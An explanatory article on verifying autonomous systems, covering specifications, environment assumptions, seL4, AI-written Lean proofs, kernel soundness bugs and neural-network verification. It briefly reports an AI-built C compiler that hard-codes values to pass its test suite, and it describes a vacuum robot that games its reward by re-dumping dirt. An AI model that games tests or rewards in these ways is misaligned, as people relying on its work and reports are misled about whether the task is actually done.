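# Verification, validity and security of autonomous systems

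## Three questions about an autonomous system: is it built right, is it the right thing, can it be tampered with

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and chooses actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars, some trading programs and some weapons. When such a system does harm, the builders may have made a mistake, so that it does not meet its specification (the precise statement of what it must do). The specification may itself be wrong, because it omits something people need or rests on a false belief about the world. Or someone may have tampered with the system. Engineers study these three problems separately, as verification, validity and security, because fixing one can leave the others in place.

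The division in this form comes from Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda first published in *AI Magazine* in 2015. They defined verification as "how to prove that a system satisfies certain desired formal properties", and its question is "Did I build the system right?" Validity means ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements does not also behave in unwanted ways, and its question is "Did I build the right system?" Security means preventing intentional manipulation by unauthorised parties. They also listed a fourth area, control, which concerns how people can keep meaningful control over a system once it is operating and fix it if it turns out to be wrong.

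### Building the product right, and testing as verification

The distinction between building a thing right and building the right thing is decades older than the agenda. It comes from Barry Boehm, a software engineer who worked at the aerospace company TRW. *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), a set of UC Irvine lecture slides, takes its definitions from a 1984 article by Boehm. Verification is "Am I building the product right?" and validation, Boehm's term, is "Am I building the right product?"

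In Boehm's full definitions, verification checks whether the output of one phase of development fulfils the requirements from the phase before, and validation checks whether the finished software complies with the software requirements. Russell and colleagues take compliance with written requirements for granted when they ask about validity, so their question is broader than this definition of validation. Boehm took an equally broad view of the engineer's job. In *Software Engineering*, Boehm (1979) argued that engineers who turn an arbitrary set of specifications into a correct program have not met their full professional responsibility, because they must also help to find an appropriate set of specifications. He described an order-processing project whose programmers did the structured programming beautifully but spent too little effort on defining what the system was for. The result was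 less efficient, more prone to error and more frustrating than the cumbersome manual procedure it replaced.

In industry, verification usually includes testing. NASA defines it as a formal process that uses test, analysis, inspection or demonstration to confirm that a system satisfies all its specified requirements. *System Verification*, an entry in the systems engineering reference SEBoK, also allows evidence from inspection, measurement, testing, analysis and calculation. Russell and colleagues are stricter, though not perfectly consistent. Their short definition is about proof, while their longer discussion includes any methods that "yield high confidence" that a system will satisfy formal constraints. In the strict sense, verification means proof, which covers every case its assumptions allow, whereas a test covers only the cases someone ran.

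Verification cannot correct a bad requirement. One sample requirement in the UC Irvine slides is that a train's doors shall open when the train is stopped. It is verified by demonstration and test, and the criterion for success is that the doors open once ground speed equals zero. A train that stopped in a tunnel between stations and opened its doors would meet this criterion.

### What a verification theorem covers

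Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its computer and brakes take 0.5 s to respond to a sensor report. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m in that time. The brakes then slow it at a steady 8 m/s² on a dry road. Stopping from a speed *v* at a steady deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*, which here is 400/16 = 25 m, so the car stops in 35 m in total. Suppose also that engineers have proved that, in every possible run, the control program orders full braking whenever the sensor reports an obstacle within 35 m.

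That proof completely rules out failures in which the code departs from the design. If a programmer had typed 30 where the design had 35, the car would have only 20 m left for braking after its response time, and it would reach the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Such mistakes can be fatal. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) attributes the failures of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine to relatively straightforward programming errors, and contrasts these failures with disasters in which the software satisfied its specification.

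From the proof about the program the engineers can derive a theorem about the car as a whole. It has the form that Russell and colleagues give for any such theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The environment assumption φ gathers up what the engineers took for granted. The car goes no faster than 20 m/s, the response takes no more than 0.5 s, and the road allows braking at 8 m/s². The sensor reports anything in the lane by the time it is 35 m ahead, and reports nothing that is not there. Nothing in the lane moves towards the car. The requirement ψ is that the car comes to rest by the time it reaches the obstacle. (A real design would add a margin; leaving it out keeps the sums short.)

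A car can fail despite this theorem, because φ may be false in the world or because the car may satisfy ψ and still behave badly.

Rain is enough to make φ false. On a wet road the same brakes slow the car at only 4 m/s², so the braking distance doubles to 50 m and the car needs 60 m in all to stop. When the sensor reports an obstacle at 35 m, the car travels 10 m before it starts braking and has 25 m left. It hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 25) = √200, or about 14 m/s, even though the program contains no errors and ordered full braking at the right moment.

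Something similar may have caused an accident at Warsaw airport, where an Airbus A320 landed on a rainy day. According to van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*, a possible cause was the false assumption, in the reasoning behind the braking logic, that the plane's wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. When the tyres ride on a film of water, the plane moves but its wheels do not turn, so software that relies on this assumption treats the moving plane as stationary.

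Russell and colleagues illustrate a wrong requirement ψ with a robot vacuum cleaner from Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig. The robot's task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can dump the contents of its dirt container. So it repeatedly dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. Each round adds to the total dirt cleaned up, and a proof that the robot maximises this total would be sound. But the owner wanted a clean floor, so the requirement should have been about the state of the floor.

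The car has the same weakness even on a dry road when every assumption holds. Suppose a plastic bag drifts across the lane, and the car detects it and brakes as hard as it can. A van is following 20 m behind, with equally good brakes and a driver who takes 1.5 s to react. The van needs 55 m to stop, 30 m while the driver reacts and 25 m while braking. It has only 45 m, the 20 m gap plus the 25 m the car covers while braking, so it hits the back of the car. The car satisfied ψ by stopping before it reached the bag, but ψ made no exception for objects that are not worth an emergency stop.

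Suppose that somebody wants a crash and interferes with the sensor. If the attacker hides an obstacle, no report arrives and the car drives into it at the full 20 m/s. If the attacker fakes an obstacle, the car makes an emergency stop on an open road. Either way, the attacker has falsified the part of φ that concerns the sensor. The logic is the same as with rain, so it is open to dispute whether security is a separate question. But an attacker, unlike rain, can choose the moment when interference will do the most harm. Designers also have to decide how many such attackers to allow for. Van Lamsweerde, whose running example is an automatic handbrake, asks whether its designers should consider a thief who releases it.

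| Case | Assumption φ | Requirement ψ | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wet road | false | broken | car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s |
| Plastic bag | true | met | van hits the car from behind |
| Hidden obstacle | false | broken | car hits the obstacle at 20 m/s |
| Faked obstacle | false | met | car makes an emergency stop for nothing |

None of these cases refutes the theorem, because only a case with φ true and ψ broken would do that. The theorem doesn't cover what happens when φ is false. In the plastic bag case, φ was true and the car did what the engineers had proved it would do. In the faked obstacle case, φ was false and the harm came from satisfying ψ, a combination that Russell and colleagues single out.

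### The world, the program and what connects them

The theorem about the car combined a fact about the program with facts about roads, brakes and sensors. Different people have to establish these two kinds of fact. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave gave the standard account of how they fit together. Their worked example, in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995), is a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo.

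The zoo wants to keep out anyone who hasn't paid and let in anyone who has. The small computer that controls the turnstile cannot detect when a visitor enters. It receives a signal when a coin goes in and another when someone pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. To meet the zoo's requirements, it must therefore rely on facts about the turnstile. A visitor must push before entering, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Hydraulic damping delays entry until at least 750 milliseconds after a push, and at least 10 more pass before the next visitor can push. From these facts Jackson and Zave derive a rule the computer can follow: when the number of pushes equals the number of coins, it must lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds.

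What the zoo wants is the requirement, R. The facts that hold whatever the computer does are the environment properties, E, which engineers also call domain knowledge. The rule about locking is the specification, S, and it has to meet strict conditions. It may mention only events that the computer shares with the world, it may constrain only events that the computer controls, and it may not depend on the future. Jackson writes the relation between them as

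E, S ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S by deduction, with no further knowledge of the environment. That last condition is what makes the formula useful. If the argument turns out to need one more fact about the turnstile, the fact has to go into E, where somebody can inspect it. Suppose that the damping fluid leaks and visitors slip through in half a second. The computer still meets S, people get in free, and the formula shows where to look.

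For the car, E is φ, R is ψ, and S is the rule that the program orders full braking whenever the sensor reports an obstacle within 35 m. Jackson and Zave reserve the word "specification" for S, but work on verification also uses it more broadly, for the whole of what a system must do, ψ, under stated assumptions φ. A programmer can establish S without knowing anything about rain, as long as someone else does. Jackson counts this division of labour as the practical value of the scheme.

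This division matters more for robots and vehicles than for ordinary software. Russell and colleagues observe that the correctness of a conventional program is relative to a fixed and known model of the computer, while a robot works in surroundings that its designers know only in part. They suggest that it may be practical to verify that the system acts correctly given the information it has, without modelling the real environment. The rule about reported obstacles is a theorem of this kind. It can be proved because it is about reports, so it gives no protection against a report that is missing or false. Zave later made the general point that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

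### Why nobody can prove that a specification is the right one

A proof connects one formal statement with another, so proving that a specification is right would require a second formal statement, of what people want. Russell and colleagues point out that nobody has such a statement, since "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition. If somebody supplied one, it would be a more general specification, and one could still ask whether it captures what people want.

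Proofs between levels are still worth having. Van Lamsweerde describes chains of them for the automatic handbrake. A rule about variables in the controller entails that the brake releases when the engine speed rises, which in turn entails that it releases when the driver wants to set off. Each step needs assumptions, however, and one of them is that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. Starting the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so a correctly derived controller could release the handbrake when the driver doesn't want to move. Finding this error requires knowledge of cars, because the deduction itself is valid.

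Logic can't determine the requirement at the top of the chain, so someone has to choose it. Jackson and Zave ask whether the requirement for the zoo's turnstile is about controlling a turnstile, admitting visitors, or making a profit. If it is about profit, the developers might properly recommend selling the zoo and redeveloping the land. Jackson and Zave settle the matter by fixing in advance which events in the world the requirement may mention. This makes the requirement definite, but the zoo's owners might have chosen different events.

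Assumptions about the environment are also hard to prove because, as Jackson argues, the physical world is informal. A programmer can rely on the manual's description of a computer instruction because engineers built the computer to behave that way. Nobody built the physical world to fit a description, so any general statement about it may have unlimited exceptions. For example, "the road allows braking at 8 m/s²" has exceptions for rain, ice, gravel, wet leaves, spilt diesel and worn tyres, and nobody can show that the list is complete. A thousand dry days of braking at that rate would not prove the statement, since a single later observation could still refute it.

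A requirement that states the need in ordinary language can be impossible to verify. Boehm quotes an example from a 1961 paper by W. A. Hosier: "The program shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it." No one can demonstrate that a program meets this requirement, because "satisfactorily" is undefined. Replacing that word with numbers makes a proof possible, but the numbers only approximate the need. The need may also change. Boehm reports that at one IBM software organisation, the average project's requirements changed by 25% during development.

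Engineers can still find errors in specifications by having experts read them, simulating their consequences and watching people use early versions. These methods produce evidence of varying quality, and deciding whether a specification is good enough remains a matter of judgement.

### High assurance, and four views of where it comes from

Russell and colleagues link interest in these problems to autonomous vehicles, trading systems and weapons. They discuss "high-assurance systems", which allow strong guarantees of robustness, and cite a 1994 warning by the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that society will reject autonomous agents unless there is a credible way to make them safe.

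High assurance means strong, checkable grounds for believing that a system will not fail in specified harmful ways. A car that has avoided crashes by luck does not have high assurance, however good its record, because those grounds are missing. The assurance covers only the specified harms. For example, the braking theorem, together with good evidence that φ holds, would give high assurance that the car will not run into an obstacle, but no assurance about collisions from behind.

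People who build and study autonomous systems disagree about where such grounds should mainly come from. Those who favour proof argue that engineers should verify as much of a system as they can, because a proof covers cases that no test will reach. Others think wrong specifications and false assumptions are the harder problem, and would put the effort into finding out what people need and what the world is like. Security researchers assume an opponent will search for whatever the designers left out, and they want designs that withstand that search. Advocates of measured performance would run the system long enough to count its failures, then judge it by comparing that count with the count for people doing the same job.

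## The case for proof: what a verified program guarantees

A function that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need 585 years to finish. Most programs accept far more inputs than that, so testers can only try a sample of them. A proof can cover every input because it is derived from the text of the program rather than from running it.

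Leonardo de Moura argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that proof gives a guarantee, whereas testing gives confidence of uncertain strength. De Moura created Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs for a computer to check. One of his examples is a cryptographic library whose running time must not depend on the secret key, because an eavesdropper could otherwise work out the key from the timing. If an AI rewrote this library so that it took slightly longer for some keys, it could still pass every test of its output, but an attempt to prove that its running time does not depend on the key would fail.

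A programmer, human or machine, can also write code just to pass the tests. De Moura reports that a 100,000-line C compiler built by Anthropic with AI agents in two weeks contains values hard-coded to satisfy its test suite. Proof prevents this because it also covers inputs that aren't in the tests, although a programmer can still exploit a gap in the specification.

### From a specification to a checked proof

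The braking program in the car example is simple enough to prove correct here. Suppose it stores one number, *nearest*, which starts out larger than any distance the sensor can report. In every cycle the program reads a new report, *d*. If *d* is smaller than *nearest*, the program sets *nearest* to *d*. It then orders full braking if *nearest* is 35 or less.

Engineers start with a formal specification. In plain words, at the end of every cycle, if any report so far was 35 or less, the program must be ordering full braking. They can't check every sequence of reports, because a sequence can be any length. Instead they look for an invariant, a statement that is true before the first cycle and that every cycle keeps true. Here the invariant is "*nearest* is no larger than any report so far".

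Before the first cycle there are no reports, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds at the start of some cycle and a report *d* arrives. If *d* is smaller than *nearest*, *nearest* becomes *d*, which is smaller than every earlier report. If *d* is not smaller, *nearest* stays the same, and it is no larger than *d* or any earlier report. Either way the invariant holds at the end of the cycle, so it holds after every cycle. Therefore, if any report was 35 or less, *nearest* is also 35 or less, and the program orders full braking.

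With the mistyped 30 in place of 35, the last step would fail, because a *nearest* of 33 would not trigger the brakes. The engineers would find the mistake without having to think of a test with an obstacle at 33 m.

A proof about a large program has many thousands of steps, and people make mistakes in them. So engineers write the proof in the formal language of a proof assistant, such as Isabelle or Lean, and a small program called the proof kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) checks each step against the rules of logic. De Moura puts its size at a few thousand lines. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, whether a person or a language model, because the proof kernel should reject any invalid step.

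The guarantee still depends on things nobody has proved. For instance, the braking proof covers source code, while the car runs machine code that a compiler produced from it. Engineers use the term trusted computing base for everything a proof relies on but does not prove. It includes the specification, the proof kernel, the compiler, the hardware and the runtime (the support code that manages memory and files for a running program).

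### seL4, a proved operating-system kernel

An operating-system kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so one error in it can undermine every program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel meets its specification. seL4 is a microkernel. Its designers kept it to 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code by moving jobs such as device drivers outside it.

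The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. An abstract specification sets out what each operation does, an executable specification sets out how, and the C code is what runs. They then proved that each version refines the less detailed one above it, which means it can do only what the less detailed one allows. For example, the abstract specification allows the scheduler, which decides which task runs next, to pick any task that is ready to run. The executable specification has the scheduler search the ready tasks in order of priority, so the abstract specification allows whichever task it picks. Since refinement holds at both steps, the C code can't do anything that the abstract specification forbids.

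Much of the work went into invariants, and the team proved more than 150 of them. One is that if an object in memory refers to a second object, the kernel can locate the first from the second. The kernel relies on this when it deletes an object, because it has to clear every reference to that object before it reuses the memory.

The team assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, the hardware, the handling of the processor's caches and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. If those assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop or follows an invalid pointer. A malicious program can't subvert it with malformed requests, because the proof holds whatever user programs do.

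The proof work also exposed errors in code that people were already using. Student projects and an effort to move the kernel to another type of processor had revealed 16 defects before verification of the C code began in earnest. Verification revealed 144 more. These were mainly typos, misreadings of the specification and places that somebody had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of proof, because the first 16 defects came from ordinary use, not a systematic search.

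Klein and colleagues concede that, as a cynic might say, their proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so it is easier to analyse.

The proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years and is about 200,000 lines long. About 9 of those years went into general tools and methods. The other 11 went into seL4 itself, five times the effort of designing and writing the kernel. Changes also took a lot of work to verify. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code but needed about a person-year.

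### How AI has changed the cost

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calculated that seL4 needed 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. Kleppmann argued that at that rate, the bugs in most software cost less than the proofs that would remove them. Developers also have little reason to pay for proofs, because users bear the losses from bugs. But language models were becoming good at writing proofs, and their false output does little harm because the proof kernel rejects any invalid proof and the model must try again. Kleppmann expected proofs to become far cheaper, and writing the right specification to become the main difficulty.

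De Moura makes the same economic argument and adds a way to write some specifications. A slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. A person and an AI write the slow version together. The AI then writes the fast version and proves that the two always give the same result.

Kleppmann thought fully automatic proof might be a few years away, but in mathematics it arrived within months. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, compares the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, with Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026. Slides from the developers of Lean describe a case closer to software, in which the computer scientist Ilya Sergey, working with Claude, verified the part of the programming language Move that checks how programs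 share access to data.

| Proof | Written by | Lines | Time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kepler conjecture | people | about 500,000 | about 20 work-years | Hales |
| seL4 | people | 200,000 | about 20 person-years | Klein and colleagues |
| Move's access checker | one researcher with Claude | 39,000 | 27 working days | Lean |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | AI | 13 million | 11 days | Hales |

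Line counts exaggerate the gain, because AI-written proofs are wordy. Hales mentions one on sphere packing in 24 dimensions that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning. The model that proved Fermat's theorem also followed a 1995 exposition of the original proof, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. The Move project is a better guide to how much work software proofs take, and AI saved less work there. The project would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI, and Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies.

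By late 2026 AI was also writing formal proofs of results that no human had proved. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies a 17-million-line proof, a day after its release. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, has 2.5 million lines, and that one other repository already exceeds 50 million. Proofs about software are smaller, but a Microsoft engineer who works on the company's cryptographic library has said, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

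### A proof about zlib, and an attempt to break it

Early in 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. Claude had no special training in theorem proving and worked with little human guidance. According to de Moura, Claude wrote a readable Lean version, ran the library's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved its key properties as theorems. The fourth step, a faster version with a proof that it matches the readable one, was still under way when de Moura wrote.

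The main theorem is about a round trip. For every sequence of bytes shorter than 2³⁰ bytes (about 1 GB), and at every compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

No test suite could establish this, since there are more possible 100-byte sequences than atoms in the universe. The size limit came from how Claude built the proof, and a later version of the theorem replaces it with a maximum the caller chooses.

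But the equation doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the original. A pair of functions that returned the data unchanged would satisfy it. The equation also doesn't cover decompressing a file that the compressor didn't produce, such as a corrupted download or a file made by an attacker, and it sets no limit on time or memory.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* is an account of an attempt to break this library in April 2026. The blogger used a Claude agent and fuzzing, a kind of testing in which a program generates huge numbers of odd inputs and watches for crashes. To avoid discouraging the agent, the blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing in the files revealed that the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers then ran for about 19 hours and made 105,823,818 runs.

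They found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code, but they did find one in the Lean runtime, in the function that reserves memory for arrays. To store *n* bytes, the function requests 24 + *n* bytes, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. The total is held in 64 bits, so a total of 2⁶⁴ or more wraps round to a small number. If an attacker sets *n* to 2⁶⁴ − 1, the total becomes 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may write far more than that, overwriting whatever lies beyond the reserved space. A 156-byte zip file was enough to trigger the error, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

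The fuzzers also crashed the library's zip archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. A zip file records the size of its contents, and the program used this figure without comparing it with the size of the file. A tiny file with a recorded content size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory.

The round-trip theorem only partly explains why testing found no bugs in the library's own code. Lean's type system prevents many memory errors even in unverified programs, and the fuzzers looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, not the wrong outputs that the theorem rules out. For a more direct comparison, the blogger cites a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified C compiler, in which testers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation stages.

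### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provides the fullest evidence on where verified software fails. In a distributed system, several servers work together and must keep their data consistent even when messages go missing. Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three such systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, fed it faulty network traffic and damaged files, and found 16 bugs.

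| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer joining the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | a duplicated message makes a server restore an old value |
| Verification tools | 3 | an interruption makes the tool pass an incorrect program |
| Specifications and test cases | 2 | the specification lets a server carry out one request twice |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Most of these bugs come from a false assumption about the environment, like the wet road in the car example. Chapar's proof relied on the network delivering every message exactly once, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Verdi's servers treated the result of one network read as a client's whole request, so a request that arrived in pieces could crash them.

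Some of the bugs crashed servers, some gave clients wrong answers, and one let a client inject extra commands. But Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the proved protocols, though they looked specifically for them in a study that took more than eight months. They did find many protocol errors among the known bugs of mature systems without proofs.

Proof therefore eliminated the hardest kind of bug, but users of the three systems still faced crashes and wrong answers. A valid proof rules out departures from the specification by definition, so the zero in the table confirms that the proofs were sound but does not measure how reliable the systems were as a whole. The researchers also acknowledge that three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample.

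Fonseca and colleagues' more useful finding is that the bugs were concentrated in parts that typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted computing base. That makes it practical to test those parts thoroughly. The researchers built a set of testing tools that checks the borders of the verified code rather than the code itself, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Proof thus makes testing more effective, because testers don't have to cover the whole program.

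### Contradictions in Lean

The verification tools are part of the trusted computing base too, and in 2026 AI models became good at finding faults in them. In September the security firm Trail of Bits published a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits on one screen. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains how it works.

Lean has a function that extracts part of a string. For a request for one byte far past the end of the string, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Proofs in Lean normally use the logical definition, but the `native_decide` command runs the compiled code and accepts its result as true. Trail of Bits proved from the definition that the extracted part was empty, and used `native_decide` to prove that it contained text. Together, these results imply that an empty string equals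 a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's theorem.

The proof kernel correctly worked out what follows from a false axiom. `native_decide` adds an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, that the compiled code's answer is correct, and here the compiled code was wrong. The command had put the compiler into the trusted computing base. Anyone can check for this, because Lean will list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for this one included the extra axiom. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports the same check on that proof, which found only Lean's three standard axioms.

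A real flaw in the kernel had come to light two months earlier, in July, when the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to a missing check in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions. The kernel could leave an ill-formed expression unchecked and then accept a proof of a false statement. This time the list of axioms would not reveal the problem. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the bug.

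People who depend on a proof can have it checked again by a second kernel that someone else wrote, but an old version of nanoda, the main alternative kernel for Lean, also accepted the Collatz proof. The proof exploited a bug in each kernel, and the two bugs were unrelated. Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, took this as evidence against relying on a second kernel. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and argued that Lean's kernel contains too much. De Moura answered that fooling both checkers had taken two separate bugs, one of which was already fixed. He also reported that an AI from OpenAI had since found more bugs in the official kernel, and that nanoda caught every one. This partly answers Paulson's objection, although nobody had yet used those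 bugs to pass off a false theorem.

### Extending the proof to its own foundations

Engineers can shrink the trusted computing base by proving parts of it. The seL4 team has done this since 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*, the proof now extends to system start-up, high-level security properties and binary code, the last of which reduces reliance on the compiler. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used seL4 in vehicles under its HACMS programme.

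Lean's developers responded to the kernel bugs in the same way. In October 2026 they released con-leche, a proof kernel that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, an engineer at the Lean FRO. Since a faulty compiler or runtime could still spoil the result, Breitner also had AI translate con-leche into another language, Rust, with a proof that the translation follows the same method. A fault would now have to occur in both languages' compilers or runtimes to go unnoticed. Some circularity remains, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. Even so, the chance that an error survives all these checks is very small. Breitner adds in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI try to exploit a bug in Lean without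 being told to.

Production software often has a larger gap between what is proved and what runs. Cedar is Amazon's language for rules about who may access what. Amazon proves security properties of a model of Cedar written in Lean, and its engineers then compare the model with the production code by running both on the same inputs. The proof covers every case for the model, but only testing connects the model to the code that customers use.

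Even in mathematics, a formal statement can differ from what its readers think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because whole numbers in Lean include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

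For the Riemann hypothesis, it was easy to check what had been proved, because experts had long since vetted the formal statement and two tools confirmed that the proof was of exactly that statement. Other theorems are harder to state. One AI system has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, and a reader who wants to be sure what it proved must check about 5,600 lines of definitions. A software specification can be even harder to check, because programmers may not have an agreed statement to compare it with, as mathematicians do.

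## Extending proof to learned components and their surroundings

The proof about the braking program begins with the sensor's reports. In a self-driving car, a report such as "pedestrian, 33 m ahead" usually comes from a neural network, which turns a camera image into a label by multiplying and adding millions of numbers. Most of these numbers are the network's weights. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the network gives the right labels for a large collection of example images. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from this kind of training.

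The method that worked for the braking program fails here. That proof needed an invariant about *nearest*, which an engineer could find by reading the program because *nearest* has a clear meaning. A single weight among millions has no meaning that anyone can identify, so an engineer cannot find an invariant by reading the weights.

Engineers also lack a specification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the logics engineers use to specify a robot's behaviour. In one example, a robot must never enter a conference room while the room is busy. The formula for this rule takes "busy" as a basic fact, and a separate function determines when the room is busy. A rule that a car must always brake for pedestrians would be just as short, but its function would have to determine which images contain a pedestrian. Nobody knows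 how to write that function, which would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector and make the network unnecessary.

### Bounds over a region of inputs

Narrower statements about a network can be proved, such as "for every input in this region, the outputs stay within these bounds". The most common is local robustness. An engineer takes one photograph that the network labels correctly, allows every pixel to change by up to a small amount ε, and tries to prove that no combination of such changes alters the label. The engineer does not have to define "pedestrian", only to know that this photograph shows one, but the proof covers only images almost identical to it.

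A tiny network is enough to show how such proofs work. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Suppose a network has one input *x*, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and its output is

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

The task is to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method is to work out an interval for each unit and add the intervals. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*) each lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows both units to reach 1 together, which would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

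Splitting the region at *x* = 0 removes the problem. If *x* is between 0 and 1, −*x* is never positive, so ReLU(−*x*) is 0 and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, ReLU(*x*) is 0 and *y* is again at most 1. The two halves cover the whole region, so *y* never exceeds 1 and the claim holds.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier (the program that searches for a proof) quickly computes a bound over the whole region. If the bound is too loose, it splits the region and bounds each piece separately, and it keeps splitting until it has proved the claim for every piece. It also tries individual inputs in case the claim is false. If the claim had been that *y* never exceeds 0.9, trying *x* = 1 would have refuted it.

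Verification is difficult because a network can have so many pieces. Within each half of the example, each ReLU is either off, with output 0, or on, passing its input through. Once the verifier has fixed every unit as on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula, whose largest value is easy to find. But *n* units have 2*ⁿ* combinations, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Verifiers rarely need to check them all, because many units stay on or stay off throughout a small region. In the worst case, though, the running time of every known method grows exponentially. ReLU networks can encode any logic puzzle about true and false variables, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle.

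Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is at most (1 + *x*)/2, the straight line joining its values at the two ends. Likewise, ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these two bounds cancels *x* and gives a total of 1, which proves the claim without splitting. This works because the linear bounds keep the information that both units depend on the same *x*, which intervals lose. In large networks, linear bounds are also loose, so the best verifiers combine them with splitting and run both on graphics processors.

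### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

These methods have historically been tested on a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 units in six layers. Its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Because the inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, engineers can write exact properties for these networks, which they can't do for a pedestrian detector.

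Researchers published ten such properties in 2017. Some checks took seconds, some took days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 combinations of property and network, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. One of the three, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45.

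ACAS Xu was one of 24 benchmarks in the competition's main track, which together had 3,373 instances. An instance is one property of one network, with a time limit. The smallest networks had around a hundred parameters and the largest had 138 million. A tool scored 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and scored nothing if it ran out of time. Thirteen tools took part, and these were the top four:

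| Tool | Instances solved | Share of 3,373 | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 0 |
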